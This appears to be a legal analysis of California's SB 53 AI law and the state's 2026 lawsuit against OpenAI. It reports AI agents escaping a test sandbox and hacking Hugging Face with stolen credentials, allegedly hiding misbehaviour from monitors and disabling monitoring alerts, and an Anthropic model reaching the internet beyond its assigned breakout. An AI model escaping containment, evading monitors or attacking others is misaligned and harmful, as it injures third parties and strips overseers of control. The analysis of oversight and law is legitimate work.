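No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI sued Attorney General Bonta in December 2025, bringing a constitutional challenge to another California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less exposed to that complaint because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

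The more serious precedents come from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about a law that required online businesses to assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, which is a disputed subject.

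California would answer that those laws pushed companies to take positions on other people's speech, while SB 53 asks a company to describe its own product testing. Courts give the government much more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product. A statement that an outside laboratory tested a model on a certain date fits that description well. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgment, which is less clearly factual and uncontroversial, so the summaries of risk assessments are probably more vulnerable than the rest of the transparency report.

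The ban on misstatements raises a different problem because it covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The government can generally punish false claims that a company makes to sell its product, but the ban could also apply to an executive's essay or testimony against a bill. The First Amendment protects some false statements in political debate, even careless ones, while SB 53 excuses a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. A court might therefore limit the ban to commercial claims and leave it in force for system cards.

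The duty to comply with a framework is the least likely of the three to be struck down, because it mainly regulates what a developer does. If a court struck down the duty to publish, it would have to decide whether the duty to comply could stand without it. The severability clause supports keeping the duty to comply, but the Attorney General would then enforce promises that the public could not read.

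## California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on another business. It is the main evidence so far of how the state acts when a large developer's safety practices fall short. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by then, but the complaint's caption lists only two older laws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

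In July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during an internal hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

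The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's complaint, and involved about 700 agents, according to International Business Times UK. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

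### Whether SB 53 required a report

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That description of the law is accurate for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What fits the attack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents broke into a company that hosts AI models | Any report of an injury, or of access to a frontier model's weights |
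| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Any report of an injury |
| Deception by a frontier model against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got past OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence that they did so by deceiving OpenAI |

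The third kind of incident is the closest match in ordinary language, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, even though the failure inside OpenAI would have been the same. For this kind of incident, the duty to report depends on whom the agents happen to harm, which is a poor measure of how well the developer controls them.

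The fourth kind of incident does not require harm, and it is the only serious basis for arguing that OpenAI had to report the attack. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this kind, and only when a test is designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

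In a contrasting Anthropic test from April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. If Mythos deceived Anthropic to escape, the exclusion might cover the breakout, because the researcher had asked for it, but is less likely to cover the internet access.

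Deception would be hard to prove in the July attack. Exploiting a flaw in a server is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone, and when the agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, they deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. But *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI has developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Even if the agents hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors in July, the state would still have to show that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous attack on an outside company is fairly good evidence of that, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight. But the attack would have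 to suggest a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, not just more break-ins.

A later discovery may fit the fourth kind better. In early October, according to the same article, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply to ordinary internal work.

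SB 53 incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one for either event. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July attack. Those authorities may or may not have included the Office of Emergency Services.

Later events suggest the gap is large. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, which was already investigating the company, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state presents the number as an admission. Confidential reports may also have covered some of those events, but SB 53 does not require a report merely because a developer loses control of a model.

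Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that co-sponsored SB 53, told KQED that the attack was the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. Senator Wiener said he still considers the law strong but does not think the work is finished. OpenAI's request in August for a duty to monitor models during training and testing also implies that the present law does not impose one.

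### Whether OpenAI departed from its framework

A developer can depart from its framework without causing a critical safety incident, so the reporting gap does not determine whether OpenAI violated SB 53. In July, OpenAI's named framework was the Frontier Governance Framework, so the state would have to find a promise in that framework that OpenAI broke.

OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable does not help California's case much, because the agents escaped during an evaluation, which SB 53 does not treat as deployment. Unless OpenAI used "deploy" more broadly in its framework, it could run a badly contained test without breaking that commitment.

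OpenAI's promises about internal use, which every framework must cover, are more relevant. A firm promise to monitor every internal use would probably cover the July test. A promise to apply "appropriate" measures would let OpenAI argue that it considered its measures appropriate at the time, even though they failed.

According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The admission is damaging, but a researcher's recommendation is not a promise in a framework. In the opening pages of its complaint, California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the state does not identify those policies or mention the company's SB 53 framework there.

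An internal policy could still help prove a departure. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to implement its framework as well as publish it, and companies normally implement a framework through internal procedures. Suppose OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor certain tests, and an unpublished procedure required staff to watch the alerts. If nobody watched them, the breach of the procedure would be evidence that OpenAI had broken the published promise. But if the internal policy was stricter than the framework, OpenAI could break the policy without departing from the framework.

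OpenAI may therefore have departed from its framework in July, but this has not been proven. The public evidence is weaker than in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where OpenAI described the missing safeguard in its system card.

The case that OpenAI made a misstatement is stronger. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. If that assurance was false and concerned the management of catastrophic risk, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. OpenAI could answer that it honestly and reasonably believed its sandbox was secure. The state alleges, however, that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's defense might hold if it missed the signs, depending on how obvious they were, but not if it saw them and carried on.

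### From the states' letter to the subpoena

In the first joint response, a coalition of attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. The coalition was made up of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and demanded that it preserve its records of the incident. They also called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely.

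According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the coalition's demands was that OpenAI protect workers from retaliation for reporting "unlawful or harmful conduct". This is broader than section 1102.5, which does not protect reports of conduct that is harmful but lawful. A letter cannot expand the statute, but OpenAI could have agreed to the broader protection.

It is unclear whether California signed the letter. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an online digest that summarized Politico's reporting on 6 September. In 2025, he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

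Sources disagree about whether California's formal investigation began in August or September. The California Attorney General's release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office served a subpoena on OpenAI "yesterday" and announced the investigation "last month". The office created the release's web page late on 30 September and edited it the next morning. If it issued the release on 30 September, it announced the investigation in August. A 1 October release would place the announcement in September and the subpoena on 30 September.

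September is more likely. The office also created the page for its later release on the lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the day before it sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also places the investigation and the subpoena in September. Some of the confusion may come from Alabama's own subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August.

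On these dates, California sued only 47 days after serving the subpoena. Bonta was not satisfied with what OpenAI had produced by then. The state complains that OpenAI handed over redacted and already public material, and alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

### What California alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may identify later. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, is 31 pages long. The complaint makes two claims.

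The first is under the Unfair Competition Law. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. Beyond Hugging Face, the allegations include access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and an attack in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

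The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. To decide this claim, a court would have to judge the testing itself, regardless of what OpenAI promised. In this respect, the claim resembles SB 1047, the vetoed bill, more than SB 53.

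CBS News reported that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK explains that these are occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. KPBS says the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

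California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both named companies liable, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be much larger.

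### Whether the suit uses SB 53

California does not seem to be asking for a penalty under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns ending public nuisances. It does not cite section 22757.15, SB 53's penalty section. The press accounts report the same two claims and give the penalty as the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500, not SB 53's $1 million.

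SB 53 could still play a smaller role in the suit. An Unfair Competition Law claim can rest on violations of other statutes, and the caption need not list them all. The state could have included a departure or misstatement under SB 53 among OpenAI's unlawful practices, but no press account of the suit mentions one. Given the allegation about unauthorized access to other systems, the state may rely on computer-crime laws instead, though that is also an inference.

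If the state's claims rely on SB 53, the case could give courts their first chance to interpret the duty to comply with a framework. Otherwise, California could win without proving that OpenAI broke any promise in its framework.

### Why Bonta may have chosen older laws

The relief Bonta wants is on record, but he does not appear to have explained why he chose these claims. The reasons below are inferences from the laws and the facts.

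The clearest reason to use the older laws is their remedies. SB 53 expressly provides only a penalty, while Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. An order to monitor agents and isolate tests would also bind OpenAI regardless of what its framework contained. But the difference in remedies does not explain why he would leave SB 53 out, since he could have asked for its penalty as well.

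The timing of the conduct may better explain the use of public nuisance and unfair competition law. The attack happened during testing, while many of the promises in a safety framework concern deployment. The older laws don't focus on deployment, and they may also cover earlier conduct. California alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured the public about its safeguards. Any assurances it gave before 1 January 2026 cannot violate SB 53, but some could still support an unfair competition claim.

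The older claims may also be easier to prove. To show a departure from the framework, California would have to identify a promise that applied to the July test, establish its meaning, and prove that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI could defend its interpretation, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. To show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, the state can compare them with the company's published reports on the attack. The Unfair Competition Law also lacks SB 53's exception for misstatements made honestly and reasonably.

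SB 53's definitions explain less about why Bonta did not sue under it. They probably prevented a claim that OpenAI failed to report the Hugging Face attack, but a claim over a departure or misstatement does not require a critical safety incident. Bonta may also have wanted to avoid giving OpenAI a chance to challenge the new law in a case he could bring without it, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced him.

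Bonta probably turned to the older laws because of the remedies they offer. The best explanation for why he did not add a direct claim under SB 53 seems to be that a clear broken promise is hard to find. The lawsuit lets the state demand more documents from OpenAI, and Bonta could still ask to add an SB 53 claim if they reveal a departure from the company's framework. For conduct during the July attack, the apparent one-year limit on penalties under SB 53 would run until July 2027.

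### Employees and the lawsuit

Among press accounts of the suit, only KPBS reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Whether the alleged conduct was illegal depends on what OpenAI did. A manager who made clear that bad news was unwelcome might have damaged the company's safety culture without breaking the Labor Code. A policy that stopped employees from reporting suspected violations to the state would violate section 1102.5, and a contract that stopped covered employees from doing so would violate section 1107.1.

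Some OpenAI employees have spoken publicly despite any discouragement. The state quotes current and former staff warning of "a meaningful risk" that rapid AI progress leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

An OpenAI employee who accepts that invitation may have protection without SB 53. Section 1102.5 covers reports of a suspected violation of any state statute, including the Unfair Competition Law. Suppose an engineer knows that OpenAI told customers it constantly monitored its tests, and she has records of a week when nobody did. She can report a misleading statement to the Attorney General whether or not the monitoring was part of the company's framework. She does not have to be a covered employee under SB 53, and the state's lawsuit over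 similar statements would help her show her belief was reasonable.

The nuisance claim could widen this protection further. If the court holds that dangerous testing is itself illegal, employees could report some dangerous tests as violations even when their company has made no promise about them. That would help researchers outside safety teams, who have little protection under SB 53 when they report a danger that breaks no law. The claim is untested, so an employee who relied on it alone would be taking a risk.

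### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has mainly responded in public that the state has treated it unfairly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the lawsuit seems to target OpenAI alone. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. In October, after the subpoena, he had said that OpenAI was still reviewing its models' activity more broadly and had notified affected organizations.

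Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI hacked into computer systems without authorization. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued five developers together. Their complaint cites incidents involving both OpenAI and Anthropic, including a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

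Pointing to other offenders is a weak defense to either of California's claims, because each company made its own statements and chose its own safeguards, and Bonta could bring further cases later. But Pusateri's point should affect what a judge orders. If nobody in the industry can reliably contain such models, an injunction against one company would reduce only part of the danger, and the judge would struggle to specify what safe testing requires.

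In its statements to the press, OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened or that it lost control of its agents, and it does not respond to the allegation that it misled the public about its testing. It may well contest the details and the law in court. Press accounts through 17 November mention no answer or motion from the company, and no judge had ruled on either claim.

### The record of SB 53 enforcement

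California does not appear to have sued any developer under section 22757.15. The Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a public case. The state may have warned companies privately or opened investigations it has not announced, so the absence of a lawsuit does not prove that it has ignored the law.

Bonta did not name SB 53 when describing his priorities. According to Shopifreaks, he said he was watching whether the AI industry complies with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. SB 53 could perhaps count as consumer protection law, but it does not fit the usual meaning of any of these categories well. His office's release on the subpoena refers more broadly to the industry's compliance with "California laws", which would include SB 53.
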